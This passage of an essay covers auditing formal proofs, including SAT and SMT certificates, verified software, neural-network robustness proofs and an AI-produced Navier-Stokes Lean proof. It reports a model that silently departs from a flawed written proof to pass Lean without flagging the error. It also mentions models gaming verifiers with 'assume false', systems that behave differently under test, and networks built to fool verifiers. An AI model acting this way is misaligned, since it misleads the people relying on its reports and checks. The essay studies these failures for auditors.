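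In *Short proofs without interference*, Rebola-Pardo (2025) compares these steps to reasoning "without loss of generality". A proof about pigeons in pigeonholes might assume that the first pigeon is in the first hole, since otherwise one could swap the pigeons. Solvers use this reasoning because some arguments from symmetry become exponentially longer without it.

However, such a step can depend on which clauses are absent. Starting from x ∨ y, one solver could add x and then y. Another could add ¬x ∨ ¬y, because making only one of the variables true is enough. Both derivations are valid, but their clauses contradict one another when combined, even though x ∨ y is satisfiable. So a clause from the middle of a DRAT proof does not necessarily follow from the original problem. It does if every step up to that point was what *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) calls "implication preserving".

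This also affects an auditor who wants to know which clauses a result used. If an LRAT certificate has only RUP steps, the auditor can follow the hints back from the empty clause, much as `#print axioms` follows constants. The original clauses reached this way are enough for a contradiction, though they may not form a minimal unsatisfiable subset. RAT steps can't be fully traced this way. Rebola-Pardo (2023) explains in *Even shorter proofs without new variables* that they have no "antecedents" in the usual sense, because they depend on the whole formula. For example, the step that added x above would have no hints to follow, yet it would have failed if the formula had also contained ¬x ∨ z.

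The auditor can ask for a certificate with only RUP steps, but the proof may be much longer. It may be easier to give the solver only the clauses that seem to matter and check the new certificate. If those clauses are unsatisfiable on their own, the others were unnecessary.

### Checkers with proofs, and checkers without

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) presents a method for proving checkers correct. It calls this a better answer than the one a co-author used to give, that checkers are simple enough for users to assume they are correct.

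Bugs found later support the change. Philipp found that DRAT-trim parses a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads variable 010 as variable 8. It then wrongly treats "variable 8 is true" and "variable 010 is false" as contradictory. A companion program, lrat-check, accepts the empty clause even when the hints lead to no conflict. Either program can therefore confirm a "refutation" of a satisfiable formula.

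Several LRAT checkers do have proofs of correctness. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, compares some of them with his own tool, lrat-catcher, on a 276-megabyte certificate:

| Program | What has been proved correct | Processor time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | Nothing | 2.8 seconds | Verdict |
| lrat_isa | The checker, down to a compiler's intermediate code | 0.7 seconds | Verdict |
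| cake_lpr | The checker, down to machine code | 8.3 seconds | Verdict |
| lrat-catcher | The checker as written in Lean | 13.1 seconds | Lean theorem |

(lrat_isa read a more compact binary version of the file, which lrat-catcher handled in 10.8 seconds.)

A checker's verdict is only a message that the certificate is valid. To use it in a Lean proof, someone has to declare an axiom, and nothing proves that the axiom describes the formula the checker read. lrat-catcher instead produces a theorem whose statement refers to the formula, but it uses native evaluation, so you have to trust Lean's compiled code.

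The tool can check a certificate while the solver is still writing it, so nobody has to store the file. Szeider tried this on the empty-hexagon theorem, which says that any 30 points in the plane with no three on a line include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The solvers produced 174 terabytes of certificates for 312,418 cases, and every certificate passed.

Even so, Szeider does not claim the result as a Lean theorem. The version he used represented every imported certificate by the same constant, and each case added an axiom about that constant. The axioms for different cases contradict one another, so anything could be proved from them together. A later version gives each import its own constant, but using it here would mean solving all the cases again. An auditor who recognised each axiom as an ordinary native-evaluation axiom could easily have missed the problem.

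### Certificates that count

Clauses are poorly suited to counting. Proving that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes, for example, takes exponentially many steps with the basic rule for combining clauses. Pseudo-Boolean solvers avoid this by working with inequalities whose variables are 0 or 1.

Suppose three pigeons must go into two holes and no two may share. Let a, b and c be 1 if the corresponding pigeon is in the first hole and 0 otherwise. Then a + b ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 1. Adding these gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≤ 3, and dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≤ 1.5. The left side is a whole number, so it is at most 1. The second hole also takes at most one pigeon, so at least one pigeon has no hole. Steps that add inequalities, divide them and round are called cutting planes.

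VeriPB is a certificate format for such reasoning, and PBLean imports its certificates into Lean. Szeider (2026), in *PBLEAN*, tested two methods on a family of networks called Paley graphs. The task was to prove that every set of k points includes two joined by a line. The first method built a complete proof term for the kernel. It took 20 seconds for 29 points and exceeded the one-minute limit for every network of 37 points or more. The second compiled and ran a checker that had been proved correct in Lean. It handled the largest case, with 101 points and about 63,000 lines of proof, in about three and a half minutes. That proof is far smaller than the largest SAT certificates, but VeriPB proofs can be much shorter than SAT proofs when the argument involves counting.

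PBLean's compiled checker stores its constraints in an array instead of the slower structure in the logical definition. Szeider writes that this replacement improves speed "without weakening the proof". I think that claim is too strong, because native evaluation relies on the replacement being correct. CakePB, a separate verified checker for the same format, requires less trust in compiled code, but it outputs only a verdict.

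### The Pythagorean triples proof

A certificate shows that certain clauses or inequalities have no solution. We can conclude the same about the original problem only if a person or program correctly translated it into that form.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can split the positive integers into two sets so that neither contains all three numbers of a triple with a² + b² = c². A SAT solver needs a finite formula, so the proof uses only the integers up to 7,825. If those can't be split this way, the full set of positive integers can't be either.

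To encode the problem, let xₙ be true if n is in the first part. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses:

> x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅
> ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅

The first clause prevents the triple from being entirely in the second part, and the second clause prevents it from being entirely in the first part. The full formula has two such clauses for every triple.

If the encoding program missed a triple, an "unsatisfiable" answer would still settle the problem, because the remaining requirements would already be impossible to meet together. But if it mistakenly included 3, 4, 6, it would add a requirement that the problem doesn't have, and the formula might be unsatisfiable even though a valid division exists. The certificate would still be flawless. So an auditor of an "unsatisfiable" answer has to confirm that every solution of the original problem would satisfy the formula, but doesn't have to confirm the converse.

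Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that no such division exists. They split the problem into many cases, called cubes, and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days. The DRAT proof was almost 200 terabytes, but they published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone could reconstruct it.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a second team soon repeated the computation with a verified checker. Solving took 508 days of processor time, adding the hints took 871, and checking took 2,608. The checker confirmed that all 1,000,000 cases were impossible and that together they covered every possibility. The paper says this verifies the result "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct".

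Checking has since become much faster. In Szeider's hexagon experiment, it took about a quarter as long as solving on the cases he measured. But storage remains a problem. In August 2026, Szeider found that the link to the Pythagorean project's 68-gigabyte archive no longer worked. An auditor without another copy would have to solve the Pythagorean problem again.

### Proving the translation correct

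The encoding program can be written in Lean, with a proof that the original claim holds whenever the program's output is unsatisfiable. The certificate must then refute that output or a subset of its clauses. Together, the proof and the certificate establish a theorem about the original problem, and the auditor can read its statement without studying the clauses.

PBLean works this way for its Paley graphs, and Szeider did the same for five larger problems with lrat-catcher. One concerns placing queens on a chessboard so that they attack every square. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences listed 43 essentially different solutions for the 16 × 16 board, but the Lean theorem confirms a recent correction to 371. Another concerns the van der Waerden number 312, which is the smallest n such that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to n in red and blue contains three evenly spaced red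 numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones. The proof used almost 26 terabytes of certificates and has 914,425 native-evaluation axioms.

A verified encoding covers only the claim stated in Lean. One of the five theorems is that a certain network, a Keller graph, has no group of 128 points all connected to one another. This matters because of Keller's conjecture about filling space with cubes. The project proves in Lean that its symmetry argument is valid, but it does not prove the step from networks to cubes, so an auditor checking the result about cubes needs a separate proof of that step.

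### Proofs from SMT solvers

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine SAT solving with rules for subjects such as arithmetic. For example, one might have to show that x + y ≥ 3, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 are incompatible. A certificate can give a multiplier for each inequality. Here, multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives the contradiction 3 ≤ 2.

SMT certificates are harder to design because the solver also rewrites the problem before it starts, and the certificate has to justify those changes as well. The program Carcara can check certificates in one existing format, Alethe, and lean-smt replays proofs from the solver cvc5 in Lean. Philipp writes that Carcara is unverified and skips some steps, and that tools like lean-smt cover only part of what solvers do.

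Philipp had AI agents extend the solver z3 so that it writes certificates, and had them build two verified checkers for those certificates. When z3 cannot justify a step, it records a "hole", and the checkers reject any refutation that depends on one. The system certified all 3,726 queries from a set of 20 software packages, 3,710 with both checkers and the rest by a separate method. But the agents designed the format around those packages, which include the checkers, so he does not treat the result as an estimate for other code.

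He also found a valid certificate for the wrong problem. SMT files can contain temporary assumptions, which a later command withdraws. Sundance, a new solver, ignored those commands and kept every assumption. Given a file whose only contradiction involved a withdrawn assumption, it reported "unsatisfiable" and produced a proof. Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted the proof because the clauses Sundance wrote out were contradictory. To catch this error, the checker has to read the original file and confirm that every assumption in the proof is still in force.

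## What do proofs about software and neural networks assume?

Philipp found with Sundance that a valid certificate can refute the wrong problem. Similarly, a proof about software can be valid without applying to the program that runs. A running program is a physical process, but the proof is about a mathematical model of it, usually a function in a language such as Lean. The result applies to the computer only if the computer behaves like the model.

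Let M(x) be the model's output for input x, and R(x) the output that the machine actually produces. Theorems about programs usually have the form

> for every x, if A(x) then S(x, M(x))

where A is an assumption about the input and S is the specification, the condition that the output has to meet. The kernel can confirm this. But the user wants S(x, R(x)), which also requires that A(x) is true of the inputs that arrive and that R(x) = M(x). In practice the auditor has to accept several premises:

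- The specification captures what users need. If it only asks a sorting program for a list in increasing order, a program that always returns the empty list will pass.
- The inputs satisfy the theorem's assumptions, or the program handles other inputs safely.
- The compiler produces machine code that behaves like the source code.
- The runtime and libraries match the model. The faulty text function that Trail of Bits found broke this premise.
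- The processor and memory work as their designers intended.
- The operating system, disk and network behave as the model assumes, and the program doesn't run out of memory.

The library premise failed in cryptographic software that the company Cryspen described as formally verified. Symbolic Software's very critical *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reports that the software used an unverified replacement on processors without built-in support for SHA-3, a function that computes short fingerprints of data. The replacement passed on the wrong arguments, so the software produced wrong fingerprints without reporting an error. Cryspen fixed the bug. A week after that account appeared, Cryspen published Bhargavan (2026), *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, which stresses the need to explain what has been proved, against which specification, and under which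 trust assumptions, all of which are worth asking anyone who offers verified software.

### lean-zip and its round-trip theorem

zlib is a widely used C library for compressing data. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura describes an experiment by Kim Morrison in which Claude, a general-purpose AI model, rewrote zlib in Lean and proved properties of the result with little human guidance. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the project, lean-zip, took about 660 sessions with Claude Code between February and April 2026. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, puts the proof at 32,000 lines.

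With shorter names for the functions, the main theorem is

```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `data` is any sequence of bytes, `level` is the compression setting, and `.ok data` means decompression succeeds and returns `data`. The hypothesis `hsize` limits the theorem to data smaller than 1 GiB (1,073,741,824 bytes). The usual English summary, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, omits this limit.

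De Moura calls the limit an artifact of how the AI built the proof. The proof relies on "fuel", a counter that limits a function's steps, and the AI chose a limit that was enough to finish the proof. By June 2026, slides from Lean's developers showed a version without the fixed limit. The caller now sets a maximum output size, and the theorem covers data up to that size.

Even if the theorem had no size limit, two functions that copied their input unchanged would satisfy it, so it wouldn't show that the output is smaller or that other programs can read it. As evidence that the Lean version agrees with the original library, de Moura cites zlib's existing test suite, which the Lean version passed. The theorem also covers only files that `compress` produced, not damaged or hostile files that a user opens from somewhere else.

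### Two faults outside the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip in April 2026 by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. An AI agent did the testing, and Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up early if it knew the code had proofs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with almost 106 million executions in total, and found two faults.

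One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no theorems about it. The code used the size stated in a file without checking it against the file's real size, so a small file with an enormous stated size could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, where an arithmetic overflow could cause too little memory to be reserved for a very large array. The program could then write past the end of the array.

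Neither fault contradicts the round-trip theorem, and fixing them would not change its statement or proof. The agent found no memory errors in the compiled application code, which is impressive for a compression library, since those written in C have a long history of such errors.

People disagreed about whether the faults counted against the proof. In a discussion started by bumbledraven (2026), titled *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, the commenter ctmnt called the title odd because the proved code had no bugs. Weissenbacher (2026) made a similar point to the computer scientist John Regehr, noting that the problems were in the parser and the runtime. Others replied that people run the whole program. If an attacker exploits a memory error, the victim will care little that it was in the runtime, particularly if the program was advertised as "verified".

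I think ctmnt and Weissenbacher are right about the proof, and their opponents are right about the product. The theorem never covered the archive reader, but Lean's own slides say "proved the code correct", which suggests it covered everything. An auditor can avoid this argument by listing which parts of the program have theorems and which don't. In lean-zip, such a list would have made the archive reader stand out immediately, because it handles files from strangers and had no specification.

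The runtime fault is harder to deal with this way because every compiled Lean program shares the runtime. Unlike a kernel bug, it can make a program misbehave even though the theorem about the program is true.

### Sixteen bugs in verified distributed systems

lean-zip is one library, and one might wonder whether its faults were typical. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and must stay in agreement even when messages go missing or a server crashes. The protocols for doing this are notoriously difficult to implement. The three systems were IronFleet, written in the verification language Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, both written in Rocq.

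The study found 16 bugs. Sorted by the assumption that failed, they are:

| What the developers assumed | Bugs | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The specification demands everything that matters | 2 | A test checked the wrong variable, so it could never fail |
| The verification tools work and report their own failures | 3 | When the prover crashed, the build tool reported success |
| Messages arrive once, complete and in the expected form | 5 | A server applied a repeated message twice and overwrote newer data |
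| Disk operations finish properly, and errors mean what they seem to mean | 3 | A temporary error in opening a file made a server act as if the file didn't exist |
| Memory and message sizes are large enough | 3 | A server that had fallen far behind could crash the leading server |

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the "shim layer", the fairly short unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. Nine of those made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim-layer bugs.

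Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols themselves. For comparison, they sampled 555 bug reports from four mature systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough because those systems were much larger and had far more users, but it suggests that the proofs prevented the errors they were meant to prevent.

One bug involved a recursive function that builds a list of missing entries. Verdi's developers had proved properties of the function, and Rocq translated it into OCaml. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function used up the memory reserved for nested function calls, and the program crashed. The mathematical model had no such limit. lean-zip's archive reader also ran out of memory, but no proof covered that code.

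The build tool's bug was perhaps the most alarming for an auditor. IronFleet's package contained incompatible libraries, which made its prover crash. The build tool then misread the output and reported that verification had succeeded, even for a program with a false assertion. Testing the tools on a deliberately false claim first would have exposed this bug, and it takes only a minute or two.

IronFleet's specification omitted a subtler requirement. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and users expect a server to carry it out only once. IronFleet did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch off the duplicate check, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved from the specification that a counter could reach any value after a single operation. IronFleet's developers replied that they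 did not understand the guarantee to include carrying out each request only once, that they knew about the omission, and that an application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to clarify this.

An auditor can turn the seven-line change into a general test by breaking a feature on purpose and rerunning the proof. If the proof still passes, nothing in the specification protects that feature. Fonseca and colleagues automated this with random changes and needed, on average, 18 attempts for one IronFleet function and about 8,000 for another. A person or model that knows which feature matters should need far fewer.

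### Connecting the model to the running code

Developers have several ways to support the premise that R(x) = M(x). They differ mainly in what is left to trust.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, maintains Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. As Pant explains, Cedar's specification is a Lean program, and AWS has proved theorems about it, including that a rule forbidding access always overrides one permitting it. Customers use a separate program written in Rust. Every night AWS runs about 100 million random requests through both programs and compares the answers, and it releases a version only if they agree. If 100 million random requests produce no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement on such requests is below about 3 in 100 million, at the 95 per cent confidence level. But an attacker won't choose requests at random, and the tests don't prove that the Rust program follows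 the specification.

The tool Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean, where people can prove theorems about them. Microsoft uses it for its cryptographic library. These proofs cover every input, but the auditor has to trust the translation and the Rust compiler that builds the version customers run.

Other projects avoid Lean's compiler. SampCert, which AWS uses to add random noise to private data, has its own program for turning Lean code into deployable code, so the auditor has to trust that program instead. zkSecurity describes having AI agents write assembly code, which is very close to what the processor executes, and prove it correct directly in Lean. The auditor then doesn't have to trust a compiler, but still has to trust the hardware and the formal description of its instructions.

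Such low-level proofs can be hard to scale. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an attempt to prove that assembly code matched small Lean functions. The attempt succeeded for tiny functions, and the compiled Lean program could then call the assembly code. Neither the author nor several language models managed the proof for larger ones.

### When a model writes the code and the specification

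Until recently, the main objection to verified software was the work it required. According to ImperialViolet, the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. AI has reduced that work considerably, so auditors can expect many more proofs, and a model may also have written the specifications.

ImperialViolet's own example is a decompressor for the Zstandard format. Its decoding step uses a table of states, each of which determines a symbol and the range of states that can follow. Several language models proved four properties in about 20 minutes:

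1. The table has the right size.
2. Each symbol has the right number of states for its probability.
3. Every step leads to a valid state.
4. For each symbol that can occur and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

The author confirmed that Lean accepted the proofs and that they contained no `sorry`, but did not publish the code. The models also changed the program to make the proofs easier. That is acceptable if the new program does the same job, but an auditor should check that the theorem is about the final program.

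The four properties are strong, and a fast decoder depends on them, but they don't fully determine the table. The Zstandard standard also prescribes which states belong to which symbol, and a table that arranged them differently could have all four properties and still decode real files incorrectly. The only evidence ImperialViolet mentions that the states are arranged correctly is a comparison with three sample tables from the standard. The theorem also assumes that the function returned a table. A function that always reported failure would satisfy it, so the theorem resembles the vacuous ones described earlier.

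Benchmarks give broader evidence, though their results soon go out of date. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming tasks in Lean and scores the code, specification and proof separately. A specification scores well if it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. The best model wrote adequate specifications for about half of the tasks, but found proofs for fewer than 5 per cent on a single attempt.

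In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) supplied the specifications and asked models only for code and proofs. Success rates were 27 per cent in Lean, 44 per cent in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 82 per cent in Dafny. The problems differed between languages, so these rates can't be used to rank the languages. The rates are probably well out of date, since lean-zip and ImperialViolet's account appeared only months later. I expect specifications to improve more slowly than proofs, because a model gets immediate feedback from the checker when a proof fails but none when a specification is too weak.

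A model can also assume a condition that it was supposed to prove. Dafny and Verus both have an `assume` statement, which makes the verifier take a condition as true. `assume false` makes everything after it provable, much like an added axiom can in Lean. Both languages also have ways to make the verifier skip a function's body. Scoring programs and auditors therefore have to reject these features unless each use has a good reason. Some uses are legitimate. Google's tool Anneal, for instance, lets developers declare what an opaque piece of Rust code does, under a label containing the word "axiom", which an auditor can search for.

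Sometimes people can avoid writing a new specification. De Moura suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification, and proving that the fast one gives the same results. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that a tool generated specifications for 1,276 AI translations without a person judging each one. Translation is unusually well suited to this because the result can be checked against the original. Most new software has no such original, and any mistake in an original would carry over to the translation.

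### What a proof of robustness covers

For a neural network, it's often difficult to write down what "correct" means. For example, nobody has a formula for which images show a stop sign. Researchers therefore often prove only that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer.

Suppose an image x consists of n numbers, one for each pixel, and f(x) is the label that the network gives it. The network is robust at x, for a distance ε, if

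> for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, f(x′) = f(x)

Under this property, every image that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel receives the same label as x. The property concerns a single image x, and the label may be wrong, so a network that labels every image a stop sign satisfies it. The property also doesn't cover a slightly rotated sign, which can differ from x by far more than ε in many pixels.

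To prove robustness, a verifier tries to find a counterexample and shows that none exists. Here is a network small enough to do by hand. It has one input x, and one internal value h = max(0, x − 1). The score for "cat" is always 2, the score for "dog" is h + 1, and the higher score wins. For x = 1.5 and ε = 0.2, a counterexample would need an x′ between 1.3 and 1.7 with h + 1 ≥ 2, which means h ≥ 1. There are two cases:

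- If h = 0, then h ≥ 1 is impossible.
- If h = x′ − 1, then h ≥ 1 gives x′ ≥ 2, which contradicts x′ ≤ 1.7.

So the network outputs "cat" throughout the range. Most verified networks use this kind of function, called a ReLU, and each ReLU adds a choice between two cases. Real networks have thousands of ReLUs, so verifiers are designed to rule out many cases at once.

A proof-producing verifier outputs the tree of cases and, for each case, multipliers that combine its inequalities into a contradiction, as in SMT certificates. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such output to the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Marabou's original proof checker was an unverified C++ program. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) later built a checker in the proof assistant Imandra so that they could prove it correct, and described it in *A Certified Proof Checker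 for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

These proofs normally treat the network as a function on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the result of nearly every operation is rounded. For example, a common 32-bit format can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217.

Consider a network that computes

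> (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. In real arithmetic the result is just x, so for x = 1 and ε = 0.1 the answer is always "yes", and a verifier can prove it. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.9 + 16,777,216 rounds down to 16,777,216. The final result is 0 and the answer is "no". But 1.1 + 16,777,216 rounds up to 16,777,218, which gives 2 and the answer "yes". The network is robust according to the proof and not robust on the machine. If the program did the subtraction before adding x, the problem would disappear, although in real arithmetic the order makes no difference.

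I chose these numbers to trigger the problem, but it also affects ordinary networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard searched for inputs where rounding changes the label, and found counterexamples to robustness claims that a verifier had certified. They also built networks that would mislead another type of verifier.

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding its bounds outwards. This makes its claims about the real-number network reliable, but the deployed network also rounds, and its results can depend on the order of additions, which can differ between processors and sometimes between runs on the same processor. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) make this distinction in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built networks that detect such features of their environment and change their behaviour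 accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

Only a malicious designer would build networks like these, so they matter most when the network comes from an untrusted source. For a network that wasn't built maliciously, an auditor can ask for proof that the winning score leads by some margin. If the proof shows a lead of at least 0.01 throughout the range, and a separate analysis shows that rounding changes each score by less than 0.005, rounding can't change the label. The analysis has to cover every order of operations that the deployed software might use, and the auditor should record the hardware and software versions along with the proof.

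### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from a network's labels to the effects of an AI system on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For example, the certificate might show that the probability of a particular harm is at most one in a million.

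A certificate is attractive because people could check it without understanding how the AI works, just as they can check a proof from an untrusted prover. Testing, by contrast, covers only the situations that somebody tried, and a capable system might behave differently when it detects a test.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof can only establish facts about symbols. Whether the symbols describe the world is an empirical question that no verifier can settle. He also argues that the worst threats involve systems such as human biology, which nobody can model in enough detail, and that even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting conditions. He therefore thinks strong guarantees about the physical world are unlikely to arrive in time to help.

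Proponents accept that the guarantee is relative to the model, but argue that a world model can be useful without being complete or exact. It can deliberately allow for more outcomes than are really possible, so that a proof covering all of them also covers the real ones. It can also include uncertainty about its parameters. Developers can restrict the system to a narrow task, compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a simple backup controller when the two diverge. Engineers already rely on imperfect models when they design aircraft and bridges.

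The reply is convincing for narrow tasks, where experiments can test the model and the system has few possible actions. I find it much weaker for a general-purpose AI system that talks to people and writes software, because a pessimistic model of everything people might do with its output would rule out almost any action. A backup controller also helps only if the divergence becomes apparent before the harm occurs.

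A simple inequality shows how much depends on the model. If the certificate limits the probability of harm to δ whenever the model is adequate, then

> probability of harm ≤ probability that the model is inadequate + δ

If δ is one in a million and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is inadequate, the bound is 1.0001 per cent. A stronger proof that lowers δ to one in a billion would still leave the bound just over 1 per cent. Halving the chance that the model is inadequate would almost halve the bound, and that requires experiments and observation.

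## Does the auditor need to read the proof itself?

A Lean proof can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and there is a good argument that the auditor doesn't need to read them. The kernel confirms that the derivation t leads from the premises Γ to the statement φ. Once the auditor has read φ and its definitions, accepted Γ and chosen checkers to trust, any derivation that passes those checkers establishes the theorem equally well.

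Reading is also a poor way to find mistakes. Someone who misjudges one step in 10,000 will misjudge about ten in a proof of 100,000 steps. Referees gave up checking a proof of the Kepler conjecture that had about 300 pages of text.

A proof that exploits a bug in the checker is hard to spot by reading without a clue. Adams printed his altered Flyspeck lemma in full and expected readers to struggle to find the trick. Reading works better when the result itself looks suspicious, as with the Collatz disproof, which Gopinathan cut down to a short proof of `False`. A proof that settles a famous problem in a few lines is also worth reading closely. For an ordinary theorem, running a second checker takes less work and finds more problems.

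An auditor who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true doesn't need to read the proof. But AI companies usually publish a paper in English as well, and offer the Lean proof as evidence for it. Readers of the paper want to know whether its argument is right, whose ideas it uses and whether they can reuse those ideas, none of which the kernel checks.

### A correct Lean proof of a wrong argument

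A proof can be wrong even when the claim is true. For example, x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, but a faulty proof might say that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which the square can't be negative and x + 1 isn't negative for x ≥ −1.

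Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT, using GPT-6 Astra, a written proof that contained a false factorisation and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation instead. Anyone who treated the Lean proof as a check on the written one would have concluded that the false factorisation was right. In another test, they supplied a correct proof about matrices, and the model returned a valid Lean proof that took a shorter route and skipped the main idea.

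This happens because the model revises its Lean text until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks that text only against the formal statement and never receives the written proof. If the written proof contains a real mistake, a faithful translation can't pass, so the model can succeed only by departing from the written proof. A careful model would report the mistake, but passing Lean's check doesn't require that.

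### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

OpenAI's announcement of 8 September 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, offered "both a writeup of the proof and a formalization in Lean". On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues published a comparison describing two places where the writeup and the formalization differ, although most readers would take the announcement to mean that both give the same argument.

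One difference between the paper and the Lean version is in an estimate in Lemma 8.6. The estimate bounds the derivatives of a solution φ of the equation Nφ = F by the derivatives of F. Here F is a smooth function of two periodic variables, and N measures the rate of change in one fixed direction. To control the first m derivatives of φ, the paper uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean version uses m + 5, so it assumes more to reach the same conclusion.

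Both versions split F into waves, label each wave with a pair of whole numbers k, and add up bounds on all the waves. If F has s bounded derivatives, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)ˢ. Solving the equation loses one power of that decay, and taking m derivatives of the solution loses m more. With s = m + 4, the terms of the sum are therefore about

> 1/(1 + |k|)³

and with s = m + 5 the exponent is 4. The number of pairs k at a distance of about r from zero grows in proportion to r, so the paper's sum behaves like 1/r² added up over r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which has a finite total. Four extra derivatives are enough, and the paper's stronger estimate seems to be correct. But a reader learns this from the calculation, since Lean has checked only the weaker estimate.

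The other difference is in the proof of Lemma 10.5, which shows that two solutions with certain properties must have the same velocity. The argument looks at a region of radius R and bounds a quantity that involves the pressure near its edge. Let B measure the size of the difference between the two velocities in that region, let A measure how steeply that difference varies, and let C be a constant. The two bounds are

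> paper: (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
>
> Lean: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree, because R⁻¹ × R^(−3/4) = R^(−7/4). The rest is hard to compare, since the Lean bound depends on A and the paper's doesn't. They differ because the paper cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses only a simpler property of that operator and needs an extra step that brings in A. So the two arguments also rest on different premises, as two proofs of one theorem can.

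Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in both passages, and it answered in about three minutes each time. Their prompts were leading, since they stated a concern about unfaithful translation. However, the researchers also traced both differences through the Lean code and printed the relevant parts, so readers can check the differences without relying on the model.

### What the mismatch implies

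The mismatch does not weaken the Lean theorem, because neither its proof nor its main statement depends on the paper. The kernel accepted the proof's own estimates, and the main statement comes from the *Formal Conjectures* collection. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen himself thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem.

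Readers can't cite the Lean proof in support of either estimate, or of any other step that nobody has compared with the code, so people have to referee the paper like any other. It may still be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues expressly make no claim either way. In September the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side" (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*).

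According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the written proof could also support the theorem, but only after someone has checked it. Even then, the two proofs would not be independent, because one company's models produced both. Two differences in a 166-page paper also don't show that the proofs are distinct throughout, since they may share a strategy and most of their lemmas.

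In the code repository description that Bastounis and colleagues quote, OpenAI promises formalisations of the "results" in the paper. That is less than promising to formalise the proof, and OpenAI seems to have kept the promise for the main theorem. But Lemma 8.6 is also a result in the paper, and the closest Lean theorem that Bastounis and colleagues found is weaker than the lemma.

They also argue that faithful translation is impossible to automate in general. They say that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops, and no program can solve it in all cases. This rules out a translator that succeeds on every text, but a person or a model can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as the study did. Authors could make such comparisons much easier by listing the Lean theorem that corresponds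 to each lemma and noting any differences, as the MIP* = RE team did in its 25 notes.

### The release of 722 manuscripts

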